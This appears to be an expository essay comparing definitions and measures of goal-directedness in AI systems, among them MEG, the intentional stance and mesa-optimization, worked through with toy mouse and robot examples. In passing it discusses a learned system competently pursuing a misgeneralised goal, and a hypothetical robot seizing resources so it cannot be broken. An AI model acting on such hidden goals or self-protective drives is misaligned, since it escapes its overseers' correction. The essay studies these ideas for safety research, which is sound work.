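An example is a mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time, with a utility of +1 for getting it and −1 for missing it. A maximum entropy policy for a single decision chooses each option with probability proportional to *e*^(β × expected utility), where a higher β means a more competent mouse. The best fit is β = ln 2, which gives the two options weights of 2 and ½, so the predicted probability of going to the cheese is 2/2.5 = 0.8.

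The average log probability of this prediction is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing at random gives ln ½ = −0.69, so the mouse scores −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always takes the cheese is perfectly predictable and scores 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. Missing the cheese a fifth of the time therefore lowers the score by almost three quarters.

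A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because MEG measures how unlikely it is that the result, good or bad, was an accident. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could add a minus sign for systems that do worse than chance. Multiplying every utility by the same nonzero number doesn't change the score.

If the utility function is unknown, MEG takes the highest score over a whole class of functions, such as all functions of chosen target variables. Whether this excludes empty goals depends largely on the choice of class. If the target is the system's own actions and the class is broad enough, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by choosing targets that exclude the actions. They note that one could instead penalise complicated utility functions, which is closer to Fernandez's solution.

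The two formal versions can classify the same system differently because MEG does not test whether a mechanical explanation would do just as well. A device that reliably keeps a room at 20 degrees could get a high MEG score with temperature as the target, even if the rule "switch on when cold" predicts its behaviour perfectly. In *Agents and Devices*, that rule would count against agency.

### What happens inside decides

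*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. This definition is structural, and Hubinger calls it "very mechanistic" in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021).

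Hubinger and colleagues separate what a system has been optimized to do from what it optimizes for, if anything. The designer of a bottle cap searched for a way to keep water in a bottle, but the cap itself doesn't search for anything. They grant that even a brick "optimizes" the objective of behaving like a brick, but find this neither interesting nor useful. They also say that a table which learns the right output for each input separately will never be an optimizer, however well it performs.

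They care because training can leave a system's goal unsettled. Suppose engineers train a system to reach the doors in a series of mazes, and all the doors happen to be red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" then lead to the same behaviour. If the next maze has blue doors and other red objects, the two goals lead to different behaviour, and a system with the wrong one may pursue it very competently. A complete policy would include what the system does in the new maze, but nobody has observed that yet. Looking inside the system might reveal which goal it uses before it enters that maze.

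They also give a simple model of when search beats stored answers. Training has a budget of *P* units of optimization, and finding a system that can do *x* units for itself uses *f*(*x*) of that budget. If *N* situations need completely different behaviour, each benefits from (*P* − *f*(*x*))/*N* + *x* units. As an invented example, suppose *P* is 1,000 and finding a system that can do 10 units of search uses 500. With 10 situations, each gets 100 units from stored answers and 60 with search. With 1,000 situations, each gets 1 unit from stored answers and 10.5 with search. If the model is roughly right, training in a varied world is unlikely to produce large lookup tables, which is a reason to treat them differently from planners.

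Richard Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, also wants a definition based on cognition. He thinks the intentional stance works only when we already know which goals a system is likely to have. We know this for people and familiar machines, but perhaps not for a neural network with a trillion parameters. He adds that neither the intentional stance nor utility maximisation allows for systems that try to achieve a goal without taking the best actions. This complaint applies less to MEG and *Agents and Devices*, since both allow for mistakes.

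Ngo lists six traits, each of which comes in degrees:

- **Self-awareness:** understanding that it is part of the world and affects it.
- **Planning:** considering many possible sequences of behaviour, including long ones.
- **Consequentialism:** choosing between plans by the value of their outcomes.
- **Scale:** being sensitive to effects that are far away or far in the future.
- **Coherence:** being internally unified behind the plan it judges best.
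- **Flexibility:** changing its plans as circumstances change.

A calculator probably has none of the traits on Ngo's list. A GPS navigator is consequentialist to a limited extent, because it reroutes drivers around traffic, and it may have other traits to a slight degree. Ngo presents the list as a starting point, not a complete definition.

This view has difficulties too. Ngo asks what, if anything, a human brain represents explicitly, and objects that Hubinger and colleagues don't distinguish a planner from gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure that trains neural networks. Hubinger and colleagues themselves say that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for the coherent objectives they worry about.

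Shah's "A" agent shows why search may not be sufficient. It could score every available action by the first letter of its name and choose the one with the highest score. That is an internal search with an explicit objective, but the result is close to a constant policy. A commenter on *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* suggested forbidding objectives that depend on how we represent the actions, such as what we call them. This would exclude the "A" agent, but perhaps not one that searches for the action that moves it furthest left.

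### No verdict is independent of the observer's model

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, whether from a system's behaviour or from its internals. In their view, a measurement describes how well a formal model fits a system, not a property that the system has by itself. They don't think measuring is misguided, but they want researchers to emphasise their models' assumptions.

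Rajcic and Søgaard mainly argue that goals described at different levels of detail are very hard to distinguish unless we already have precise definitions of them. A mouse that goes to a piece of cheese might want that piece or any cheese, it might want to eat now or only to claim the cheese for later, and it might really want to stop being hungry. In general, one goal may be a state of the world that satisfies the propositions *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, while another adds one more proposition, *p*ₙ₊₁. Goals are also hard to distinguish when one proposition is swapped for a similar one. For example, it's unclear whether a mouse that wants to obtain cheese would be satisfied with the legal rights to it.

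MacDermott and colleagues give a small example of this. They put a system in a grid with a cliff and a rewarded goal region, then enlarged the region from one square to four. An optimal policy headed for the nearest goal squares. As the region grew, the policy's MEG score for the true reward fell, because success became easier and so gave less evidence of deliberate pursuit. Its score over a wide class of utility functions stayed high, because its behaviour also fitted the narrower goal of reaching only those nearest squares, which looked like the better explanation.

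One could answer that a system can have a goal even if we are uncertain which goal it has. "Wants cheese" and "wants this cheese" both predict the mouse's behavior far better than chance. But if we keep adding propositions to the goal, we eventually describe one exact history, and a goal that specific fits any deterministic system, including one that always moves left. How we classify the trivial systems therefore depends on where we decide to stop.

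In another example from Rajcic and Søgaard, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it moves. Whether the mouse counts as goal-directed depends on how we formalise its choices and what we mean by affecting the outcome. They also imagine two mice competing for the same cheese. To judge either mouse, we have to model what it thinks the other will do, and they argue that the calculation quickly becomes intractable.

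Rajcic and Søgaard don't think looking inside a system settles the matter, because very different mechanisms can serve the same goal. Part of a goal may also lie outside the system, as with a mouse that finds cheese but is aware only of looking for something yellow. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is fairly weak evidence that goals can't be read from a network's internals, because they acknowledge that a different classifier might have succeeded, and other researchers look at activations instead of weights.

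They would rather watch how goal-directed behaviour develops in simulations of many interacting agents. They are also open to the reply that goal-directedness is hard to pin down in theory but useful to measure in practice, a view close to that of many followers of Dennett.

### Where the four views part

None of these researchers ran the full battery, so some entries below are inferences from their arguments. The last row is the positive control.

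| System | Shah | Dennett and Fernandez | Ngo, and Hubinger and colleagues | Rajcic and Søgaard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant policy | No | No, if a mechanical rule predicts it as simply | No, unless an internal search produces it | Depends on which goals the model allows |
| Uniformly random policy | No | No, because a goal doesn't help to predict it | No, because it doesn't search | Depends on whether its actions can affect the goal |
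| Lookup table | No, if it fails in new situations | Yes, if a goal summarises the table well | No | Depends on the model, and looking inside doesn't settle it |
| Actionless system | No | No, because physics predicts a stone better | No for a stone | Depends on how the model describes its options |
| Cheese-seeking mouse | Yes, if it would adapt to changes | Yes with MEG, borderline if a simple rule does as well | Only if it searches or plans | Depends on how finely we describe the goal |

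The four views differ most on the lookup table. Fernandez should accept a table that plays Go brilliantly, because the table is enormous and the description "it wants to win" is short. Hubinger and colleagues should reject it. Shah's position depends on what the table contains. He rejects the tic-tac-toe table because it fails when the rules change, but his test of predicting behaviour in new circumstances would not exclude a table that also contained the right moves for every possible set of rules.

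The views differ on the constant policy mostly in what they compare a goal explanation with. Fernandez compares it with the best mechanical explanation, and MEG compares it with random guessing. A goal easily predicts the behavior of an always-left mouse better than random guessing does if the target variables record where the mouse went. Shah would not count the mouse as goal-directed even if a goal predicted its behavior well, unless that goal was of a kind that could make an AI dangerous.

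The views come closest to agreeing on the random policy, though Rajcic and Søgaard would still ask whether any action could have made a difference. They ask the same question about the stone, which other researchers readily exclude.

The cheese-seeking mouse is a borderline case, not a clear positive control, because "move towards the cheese" works equally well as a mechanical rule and as a goal. Dennett's thermostat is borderline for the same reason. For the first three views to all accept the mouse as a control, it would have to plan its route, adapt when someone moves the walls, and be easier to predict from its goal than from its mechanism.

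## Constant policies: does always doing the same thing count as a goal?

Definitions that count the always-left mouse as goal-directed usually do so because they allow the mouse's own output to be its goal. If "moving left" can be a goal, a mouse that always moves left achieves it perfectly, and so does a toy mouse whose jammed motor only moves it left.

### Shah's construction and the twitching robot

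Shah's argument that any behaviour can look like utility maximisation rests on a construction that works for every deterministic policy. Suppose the mouse makes three moves, and someone puts the cheese on a random side before each one. There are eight possible sequences of cheese positions and eight possible sequences of moves, so 64 possible histories. For the always-left mouse, the construction goes as follows:

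1. For each of the eight cheese sequences, write down what the mouse would do, which is left, left, left. This gives eight histories.
2. Assign utility 1 to those eight histories and 0 to the other 56.
3. Compare policies. The always-left mouse is certain to produce one of the eight, so its expected utility is 1. A policy that ever moves right will sometimes produce one of the other 56, so its expected utility is lower.

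If the cheese positions were fixed in advance, only the history that actually happens would get utility 1. The same steps work for the cheese-seeking mouse, with a different set of eight histories. One commenter called the result the "Texas Sharpshooter Utility Function", after the man who shoots at a barn and then paints a target around the holes.

Shah's own version gives 1 for each action that matches the policy and adds these up. A co-author of an earlier paper containing the construction noticed that this can fail when an action can end the run early. Suppose a run lasts up to ten moves, but moving left from the starting cell drops the mouse off a ledge and ends the run. The always-left mouse then gets 1. A mouse that goes right once, to safer ground, and then left nine times gets 9, so always-left is no longer optimal for the function built to fit it. Giving 0 for the rest of the run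 after the first departure from the policy fixes this. Shah agreed, and said he had been assuming runs that never end.

Shah's twitching robot is a physical example of the same idea. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* specifies that the robot just twitches. It doesn't maximise the probability that it twitches or try to keep twitching for as long as possible. Shah agrees that a robot that did so would be dangerous.

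A commenter worried that the robot might seize resources to avoid breaking down, since a broken robot can't twitch. Shah, by then picturing a random number generator wired to the motors, replied that if the robot broke, it must have been maximising a function that gave utility 1 to breaking at that exact moment. The reply shows why the construction is empty. Someone fits the utility function to whatever the robot does, so nobody can use it to predict what the robot would do to protect itself.

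### Every deterministic policy is the unique best one for something

A theorem by McGregor and colleagues suggests that requiring goals to concern events in the world won't be enough to rule out constant policies if we are also free to choose what the system believes about the world.

A "teleo-environment" combines a goal with the environment that the system supposedly believes it is in. It takes in the system's actions and returns sensor readings, along with a success signal that the system can't see. A teleo-environment *specifies* a policy if that policy is more likely than any other to succeed at least once. One can prove that a policy has a teleo-environment that specifies it if and only if the policy is deterministic.

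One half of the proof uses the argument that excluded the coin-tossing mouse from the student's second draft. A randomising policy is a mixture of deterministic policies, so if the mixture is optimal, those policies are optimal too, and the mixture isn't the only optimal policy.

The other half uses a teleo-environment in which success becomes impossible as soon as the system departs from the policy. In one such environment for the always-left mouse, the cheese appears on a random side before each move. After every left move, the environment tosses a coin, and heads counts as success. After the first right move, success is impossible.

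The always-left mouse keeps getting tosses, so it succeeds eventually with probability 1. A mouse that moves right on its fourth move gets only three tosses and succeeds with probability 7/8. If it moves right on the fourth move only when the cheese is on the right, the probability is 15/16. Every departure that could occur lowers the probability of success, so always-left is the unique best policy.

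The theorem doesn't require this environment to resemble the real one, which McGregor and colleagues leave out of their analysis. The theorem shows that, at least among deterministic systems, optimal agents don't behave in a distinctive way that an observer could test for. McGregor and colleagues call this "in a sense" a no-go result, because one might have expected them to.

They also suspect it will rarely if ever be fruitful to explain a real agent by saying that it believes it must act exactly as it does or fail. Their framework gives the permissible combinations of goal and belief but doesn't rank them, which they list as a limitation. They suspect that a way to rank them will come from bounded rationality, the study of agents with limited memory or computing power.

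The companion paper with the proofs, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), adds that the equivalence can fail when only a restricted class of policies is available, and that a much less trivial environment may specify the same policy. This qualification is important for constant policies because it allows for cases where doing the same thing every time is the best way to get something.

### Campolo's proposal that goals are short descriptions

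A natural response to utility functions that merely copy out a policy is to require a short description instead. Michele Campolo proposed a version of this in 2020. A policy can be written as a list with one action for each observation. Most such lists are incompressible, meaning that the shortest program that prints the list is about as long as the list itself.

By contrast, we can describe a policy trained to leave a maze by giving its training algorithm and a simple reward rule, such as 1 for the exit and a small penalty for every other square. The same description works in a larger maze, whereas a lookup table needs a new entry for each new square. Campolo considered it a sign of a goal when the reward rule stays short as the environment grows.

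Shah thought this was reasonable as one aspect of goal-directedness but not sufficient, because the policy "always choose action A" is extremely short and he wouldn't call it goal-directed. With four actions and a thousand observations, an arbitrary table takes about 2,000 bits, while naming the one action of a constant policy takes two. The constant policy also extends to a larger maze without change, so by this measure the always-left mouse is close to an ideal agent.

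Campolo, who had discussed the example more than once with a group at AI Safety Camp, agreed that the policy isn't goal-directed. The main reason was that the agent does nothing to make sure it can still perform action A if something goes wrong. One could still treat A as its goal, but then the agent is bad at pursuing it. Campolo suggested the word "robustness" for what the agent lacks.

Suppose the mouse has ten moves, and a trap will pin it down after the second unless its first move is to the right, which disarms the trap. A mouse that always moves left makes only two left moves. A mouse that wanted to move left as often as possible would go right once and then left nine times, so its policy in this case isn't constant. A constant policy can protect the system's ability to act only if the protective action is the one it always takes.

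Robustness is a demanding test, though. Chess programs pursue checkmate with great skill, but a commenter on Shah's essay pointed out that nobody had seen one try to kill other processes on its computer so that it could play better. Requiring that kind of self-protection may exclude chess programs as well as the mouse. The test also can't be applied to the original cheese example, because nothing threatens the mouse there.

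Another participant in the exchange suggested locality as a different criterion. The constant policy's goal concerns only its own output, which is about as local as a goal can be, and perhaps short descriptions indicate goals only when the goals are less local. Campolo found locality useful for this case but didn't want to say that goals must be part of the world.

The idea comes from *locality of goals*, meaning how far away a goal's target is. A thermostat has a very local goal because it regulates one room, while a paperclip maximizer has an extremely non-local one because its goal covers paperclips anywhere in the universe. Goals can also be classified by whether they depend on the system's internals, input, output or environment. For the always-left mouse, output and environment are hard to separate, because moving left changes where the mouse is.

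### Three MEG scores for one mouse

MEG, the score that MacDermott and colleagues propose, quantifies this difficulty. Random guessing between left and right again gives an average log probability of −0.69. For the always-left mouse, the improvement a goal gives over that value depends on the target variables, which are the features of the world that the hypothetical utility function may depend on.

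**The target is whether the mouse gets the cheese.** A utility function of this variable can favour getting the cheese, favour missing it, or be indifferent. In each case the model predicts that the mouse goes towards the cheese with some probability *r*, whichever side the cheese is on. Always moving left means going towards it half the time, so the average log probability is

½ ln *r* + ½ ln(1 − *r*).

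At *r* = 0.8 this is −0.92, which is worse than guessing. The best choice, *r* = ½, gives −0.69, so the score is −0.69 − (−0.69) = 0.

Suppose the target is the mouse's own move, with utility 1 for left and 0 for right. A perfectly competent maximiser of this function moves left with probability 1. The average log probability is therefore ln 1 = 0, and the score is 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69, the maximum.

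**The targets are the cheese and the side it started on.** The utility is 1 if the cheese started on the left and is gone, or started on the right and remains, and 0 otherwise. The supervisor used this function against the student's third draft. Moving left earns 1 wherever the cheese started and moving right earns 0, so the prediction is again perfect and the score is 0.69.

| Target variables | Always left | Cheese-seeking |
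|---|---|---|
| Whether the mouse gets the cheese | 0 | 0.69 |
| The mouse's own move | 0.69 | 0 |
| The cheese and its starting side | 0.69 | 0.69 |

In the row for the mouse's own move, the constant mouse scores higher than the cheese-seeker, which is the wrong order. The constant mouse gets the maximum score with utility functions of the move alone. The cheese-seeker goes left half the time, so such a function predicts its moves no better than a coin toss would. It can get the maximum score for its own actions only if the class of utility functions also includes functions of the observation.

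MacDermott and colleagues warn that MEG is "highly dependent" on the choice of variables. For example, they say that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it outputs wouldn't be very insightful. Too narrow a choice can miss a system's goal, since the system may be pursuing something that nobody thought to measure. They advise interpreting MEG as the evidence that a particular set of variables provides about goal-directedness.

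The last row shows that leaving the system's actions out of the targets doesn't solve the problem. Neither the cheese nor its starting side is an action, but anyone who knows both can work out which way the mouse went.

Banning observations from the targets would lower the always-left score to 0, but it would also miss real goals. MacDermott and colleagues mention systems that receive an instruction as part of their input. For example, a mouse might fetch the cheese when told to and leave it when told not to, with both instructions equally likely. This mouse scores 0 if the only target is whether it gets the cheese, and 0.69 if the instruction is also a target. A tester therefore has to decide case by case whether to include an observation among the targets, and testing the constant policy is an easy way to check what else that choice would count as goal-directed.

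### Simple goals and sparse rewards

Penalising complicated utility functions works well for excluding a lookup table filled in by coin tosses, but it doesn't exclude the always-left mouse, because "the number of moves to the left" is a very simple function. In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, Shah suggests that "take actions according to this policy" may not count as a goal for a tic-tac-toe table because it is "weird" and "complicated". The same goal may be weird for a constant policy, but it isn't complicated. Simplicity helps here only if one also asks, as Fernandez does, whether the goal explains the behaviour better than a mechanical rule.

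Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, measure simplicity differently. They ask how likely a policy is to arise from a randomly chosen goal. They consider three ways of generating a policy:

- **Uniform policy sampling** picks a policy at random from all the deterministic ones.
- **Uniform reward sampling** gives every transition between states a random reward between −1 and 1, and then picks a policy that is optimal or nearly optimal for those rewards.
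- **Uniform sparsity sampling** gives rewards to only some of the transitions before picking a policy in the same way.

A policy's goal-directedness is its probability under one of the reward-based methods divided by its probability under a less goal-directed method. A score above 1 means that choosing a goal first makes the policy more likely. Sparse rewards correspond to simple utility functions, because listing a few transitions is enough to specify them. Xu and Rivera want sparse rewards so that they can avoid explaining a policy by a "convoluted" reward function.

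A small invented example shows how this affects constant policies. A mouse lives in two rooms, A and B, and at each step it either stays or switches rooms. It has four deterministic policies, each with probability ¼ under uniform policy sampling. The mouse is very far-sighted, so it picks the policy with the best long-run average reward and considers one-off rewards and penalties only to break ties.

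With random rewards on all four transitions, the mouse should settle in A, settle in B or switch for ever, whichever gives the most reward. Staying in whichever room it starts in is optimal only if the two rooms give exactly the same reward, which has probability 0. Switching for ever is best with probability 7/24, and settling in A and settling in B are each best with probability 17/48.

Now suppose that only one transition, chosen at random, has a reward, and that the mouse breaks any remaining ties at random. A positive reward for moving from A to B makes endless switching the unique best policy, since the mouse has to come back to collect it again. A penalty on the same move makes it best to stay in A, since even a single move to B would cost something, and the mouse may then do anything in B. Working through all the cases gives these scores, with uniform policy sampling as the baseline:

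| Policy | Score with rewards everywhere | Score with one reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always stay | 0 | 0.5 |
| Always switch | 1.17 | 1.5 |
| Go to A and remain there | 1.42 | 1 |
| Go to B and remain there | 1.42 | 1 |

Two constant policies, "always stay" and "always switch", have scores on opposite sides of 1. If we rename the actions "go to A" and "go to B", the constant policies become the last two rows, and none of the scores change. So the measure doesn't depend on the actions' names, which is an advantage over definitions that fail on Shah's agent for the letter "A". It also means that a constant policy's score depends on where the repeated action leads, not on the fact that it is repeated.

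Xu and Rivera also propose dividing the probability under sparse rewards by the probability under rewards everywhere. This version fits common sense less well. "Always stay" has probability 1/8 with one reward and 0 with rewards everywhere, so the ratio has no finite value. If the mouse instead counts each step's reward 0.9 times as much as the one before, the ratio is about 4. That is still the highest of the four policies, because a mouse with rewards everywhere rarely has a reason to stay in both rooms.

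Their experiments also used 0.9. They generated 10,000 random environments with ten states and four actions, in which the system could always stay where it was. They found optimal policies for half of the environments and used random policies for the rest, then trained simple classifiers to tell the optimal policies from the random ones. Whether a policy stayed put was the most informative feature, and the policies that the classifiers rated as more goal-directed stayed put less often. This fits the low scores for "always stay" in the table.

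Rajcic and Søgaard call this work "mechanistic". The label fits an experiment in which Xu and Rivera fine-tuned the language model Llama 2 and trained a classifier on its activations. But the definition itself depends only on the policy, so it can't distinguish a mouse that plans its way to room A from one that can only turn left.

### Goals about the world only

Even the cheese and its starting side can encode a move, so some people want a stricter rule. One commenter urged Shah to consider utility functions that depend only on the state of the world, with no record of past actions. Shah objects that snapshots of the world can't capture everything people care about, and that one needs a reason to assume an AI system has preferences about those snapshots. He thinks such reasons exist, for instance that people will want to build systems that achieve things. But anyone who accepts one of these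 reasons can already conclude that the system will be goal-directed, without using the theorems about expected utility.

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that Shah had missed how the original argument works. Training usually grades later outcomes, he argued, so it would "crush out" preferences for particular histories, such as a preference for running in circles. Another commenter replied that the argument has two parts. One must first show that outcomes matter to the system, and can only then conclude that a highly competent system is dangerous. The commenter added that facts about training can show the first part, but that this part is still needed.

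Yudkowsky's point is a prediction about which systems will exist. It may explain why nobody needs to worry about encountering a superintelligent robot that only twitches. But someone writing a definition can't use it to decide whether the always-left mouse has a goal, because nobody trained that mouse.

The stricter rule excludes some constant policies. A twitch that leaves the world exactly as it was can't be the unique best way to reach any state. But a mouse that always goes left along a corridor ends up at the left-hand wall, and being there is a state of the world. Always going left is the unique best policy for a utility function that counts the time spent there, so the mouse passes.

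Separating goals about outputs from goals about the world is useful in practice, whatever one calls them. The *FAQ* on "goal agnosticism" treats the supposed defect, having goals only about outputs, as a safety property. In a goal-agnostic system, the best-fitting utility function assigns value only to the mapping from inputs to outputs, so the system has no default incentive to act on the world. A definition that counts this system and a paperclip maximiser as equally goal-directed doesn't capture the distinction that the proposal depends on.

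### When a constant action is the best response

All of this assumes that the always-left mouse ought to fail, but sometimes a goal requires a constant action. Suppose a robot has to keep a door shut for ten minutes in a strong wind. Each minute it can push or let go, and if it lets go even once, the door blows open for good. The best policy is to push every time, whatever the robot observes.

MEG handles this rather well. The target is the door, and pushing is the only way to keep it shut, so each of the ten decisions contributes ln 2 and the total is 6.93, the maximum. If someone locks the door first, pushing makes no difference. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system scores 0 for any target it can't affect, so the same constant policy now scores 0. A definition that rejected every constant policy would wrongly deny that the system has a goal when the door is unlocked.

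The theorem from McGregor and colleagues doesn't distinguish this case from the empty ones. "Push every time or the door blows open" has the same form as "move left every time or lose all hope of success". They differ because the wind is real, but the framework doesn't refer to the real environment. A tester who wants to accept the door-holder and reject the twitching robot has to add a requirement from outside the framework, such as that the beliefs attributed to a system be roughly true.

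A robot whose motor has jammed in the pushing position still has the same policy as the robot whose goal is a shut door, and it scores the same 6.93. Kenton and colleagues, whose work Xu and Rivera describe, suggest testing whether a system would act differently if its actions had different consequences, as an agent would. If someone rewired both motors so that "push" pulled the door open, and both robots could observe the result, the robot with the goal should change what it does, but the jammed one couldn't. The full policy of the robot with the goal then includes a response to the rewiring, so it was constant only over the situations in the original model. A tester should therefore check how many situations the model includes before judging a constant policy, because a policy that never varies across a great many situations is much harder to explain by a goal.

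Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, describes two cars parked in driveways, each with a couple inside. One couple are enjoying sitting there. The other couple can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea, and neither person will let the car leave for the wrong place. So far neither car has moved and they differ only inside, but the second will probably drive off once its couple agree.

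Grace uses the cars to answer Shah. She accepts that any behaviour fits some utility function, including that of a creature twitching on the ground. But she argues that if the creature has real preferences that its twitching doesn't serve, and can notice and correct this, it will probably stop twitching. She expects such corrections to make systems more goal-directed on average, and rarely to produce a creature that values one exact sequence of twitches. Shah answers that anyone who supposes a system cares about fairly simple things has already assumed that it is goal-directed. Grace grants that the arguments don't obviously apply to a creature with nothing like preferences, which presumably includes the robot with the jammed motor.

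## Uniformly random policies: is zero the right score?

A mouse that tosses a coin before every move gives no reason to think it wants anything, so most researchers would expect a definition of goal-directedness to reject it or score it zero. Some definitions accept it anyway, because a system that is indifferent to everything can meet them. Some scores come out high because nobody has worked out what random behaviour would score.

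### Indifferent utility functions

The coin-tossing mouse satisfied the student's first draft of the definition because every policy is optimal for a utility function that assigns every outcome the same value.

Banning constant functions doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the utility is 1 if the cheese started on the left and 0 if it started on the right. This function isn't constant, but the mouse can't change where the cheese started, so every policy still has an expected utility of ½. The same thing can happen with an ordinary goal, such as getting the cheese. If a screen hides the cheese until the mouse has moved, the move affects whether the mouse gets the cheese, but every policy still succeeds half the time.

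As in the student's second draft, the coin-tossing mouse's expected utility is an average over the deterministic policies, provided that the mouse can tell its decisions apart. An average equals the maximum only if all the values are the same, so the mouse maximises a utility function only when all policies do equally well. A definition can therefore exclude this mouse by requiring that at least one available policy would do worse. This rule is less strict than the student's ban on ties, which also excludes a mouse that has two equally good routes to the cheese and always takes the same one.

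### The robot run by random numbers

At another reader's suggestion, Shah came to picture his twitching robot as a random number generator wired to some motors. He said such a robot certainly wouldn't acquire resources to keep twitching.

Fitting a utility function to what the robot did can make a single run optimal, but it doesn't make a random policy optimal. Suppose the robot twitches left or right at random ten times, and someone then assigns a utility of 1 to the sequence it produced and 0 to the other 1,023. That run gets the maximum utility, but the robot had only a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing it, so the policy's expected utility was 1/1,024. A robot with the sequence stored in a table would have been certain to get 1.

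A truly random robot therefore maximises expected utility only for functions under which all its policies are equally good. But most computers calculate "random" numbers from a starting value. A robot that always starts from the same value is deterministic, and Shah's construction applies to it in full. His conclusion that the robot is harmless doesn't depend on which kind of generator it has.

### Scores with no baseline

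In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) asked language models to build the tallest two-block tower they could. The blocks had random heights between 5 and 10 cm, and each measurement was noisy, so a model had to measure repeatedly to find the tallest ones.

With three blocks, stacking two at random gives a tower of 15 cm on average, while stacking the tallest two gives 16.25 cm on average. A model that ignored the task and picked two blocks at random would therefore average 92% of the best possible height, and that percentage alone would make it look excellent.

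Everitt and colleagues avoid this by subtracting what a uniformly random policy would achieve:

goal-directedness = (actual − random) / (best − random).

"Best" means the best performance for a system with the same capabilities, because the score is meant to measure whether a model uses the abilities it has. A model that could measure perfectly and built towers averaging 16 cm would score (16 − 15)/(16.25 − 15) = 0.8. Random behaviour scores 0 and anything worse scores below 0, so the cheese-avoiding mouse scores −1. Under MEG, that mouse scores 0.69, the same as the cheese-seeking mouse.

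The formula is undefined for the mouse whose cheese is behind a screen, because the best the mouse can do is ½ and random behaviour also achieves ½, which gives 0/0. A mouse that tosses a coin there does as well as any mouse could, so it would be odd to give it a zero, which would imply that it failed to use its abilities.

A baseline is useful only if the tester measures it under the same conditions as the system. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (2026) studies systems that learn to play video games on some levels and are then tested on new ones. Its random baseline chooses among all 15 actions and plays the same levels as the trained systems.

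The paper also distinguishes between sampling an action from a trained policy's probabilities and always taking the most probable action. A uniformly random policy's actions all tie for most probable, so if the software always takes the most probable action and breaks ties by choosing the first on the list, the coin-tossing mouse becomes the always-left mouse. The paper warns that a program labeled deterministic can still sample at every step, so a tester has to check the code.

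Even when measured carefully, a score of zero can represent different outcomes in different environments. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) considered random action as a baseline because others often score it 0 and human performance 1. In Minecraft, an agent acting at random would hardly change anything, so the result would be only slightly worse than having no agent. In other environments, random actions could be disastrous. The researchers rejected the baseline for this reason.

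Their objection matters less for goal-directedness, which concerns how far a system departs from chance, not how much harm it does. But it is a reason not to treat a low score as a sign of safety, because a system that scores zero can still do serious damage if random actions would have done the same.

### Why MEG never falls below zero

MEG already contains a baseline, because it compares the best goal-based prediction of a system with random guessing. MacDermott and colleagues prove that the score is never negative and never more than the sum of ln *n* over all decisions, where *n* is the number of options. The lower limit follows in three steps:

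1. For any utility function, the uniformly random policy achieves some expected utility, and no other policy that achieves the same amount is more random. It is therefore always one of the candidate predictors.
2. As a predictor, it gives each option a probability of 1/*n*. This is the same as random guessing, so its improvement over guessing is 0, whatever the system does.
3. MEG uses the best candidate, which must do at least as well as this one.

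The coin-tossing mouse scores exactly 0 for every utility function. If a predictor gives "left" a probability of *r*, its average log probability is ½ ln *r* + ½ ln(1 − *r*), which equals ln √(*r*(1 − *r*)). Since *r*(1 − *r*) is at most ¼, this average is at most ln ½, the value for guessing, so no utility function yields better predictions than guessing.

An earlier version of the paper had a faulty proof of the bound. A reader on a forum pointed out that the average log probability has no lower limit, and thought the proof was wrong. An author replied that the proof was nonsense but the result was probably still true, and then corrected the proof.

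Both were right. Suppose a predictor is 99.9% sure that the always-left mouse will go towards the cheese. The mouse goes the other way half the time, so the predictor does worse than guessing by 2.76, and a more confident predictor would do even worse. But bad predictors don't count towards MEG when a better one is available, and random guessing is always available. The corrected proof shows only that the uniformly random policy scores at least 0, which leaves a small gap that the argument about *r*(1 − *r*) fills.

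The reader also objected that a policy is guaranteed the maximum score only if it is the unique best or worst policy. In an invented example, a mouse faced with three doors always chooses the first, which always has cheese behind it.

| Doors with cheese | Best prediction for the first door | MEG towards the cheese |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.10 |
| 2 | ½ | 0.41 |
| 3 | ⅓ | 0 |

The mouse's behaviour is optimal in every row. The author defended this pattern by arguing that following one of many optimal policies is weaker evidence of a goal, because it could more easily happen by accident. At the extreme, the mouse is indifferent between all the doors and should not get the maximum score. This seems right for a measure of evidence, but it means that a mouse in a room full of cheese scores 0 however much it wants the cheese.

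The reader also wondered whether nearly optimal policies get nearly the same score as optimal ones. The author recalled, without checking, that MEG rises with expected utility for any policy that does better than chance. This is true in Markov decision processes, where the next state depends only on the current state and action. According to the paper, a small increase in β, the competence setting in MEG's predictions, improves the prediction in proportion to the policy's expected utility minus the predictor's, so each increase improves the prediction more for a policy with higher expected utility.

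### A zero doesn't identify randomness

The same formula implies that MEG depends on a policy only through its expected utility. The always-left mouse gets the cheese half the time, like the coin-tossing mouse, so it also scores 0 towards the cheese. So does a mouse that goes left nine times in ten wherever the cheese is. A zero here means only that the mouse gets the cheese no more or less often than chance.

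Measuring the mice against their own moves gives them different scores. The always-left mouse scores 0.69, the mouse that goes left nine times in ten scores 0.37, and the coin-tossing mouse scores 0 again. If the tester allows every function of what a mouse sees and does, any policy that isn't uniformly random scores above 0 for at least one function, so the tester can identify the uniformly random policy as the only one that scores 0 for all of them. But such a broad class of functions is useless for finding goals, because it gives every deterministic policy the maximum score.

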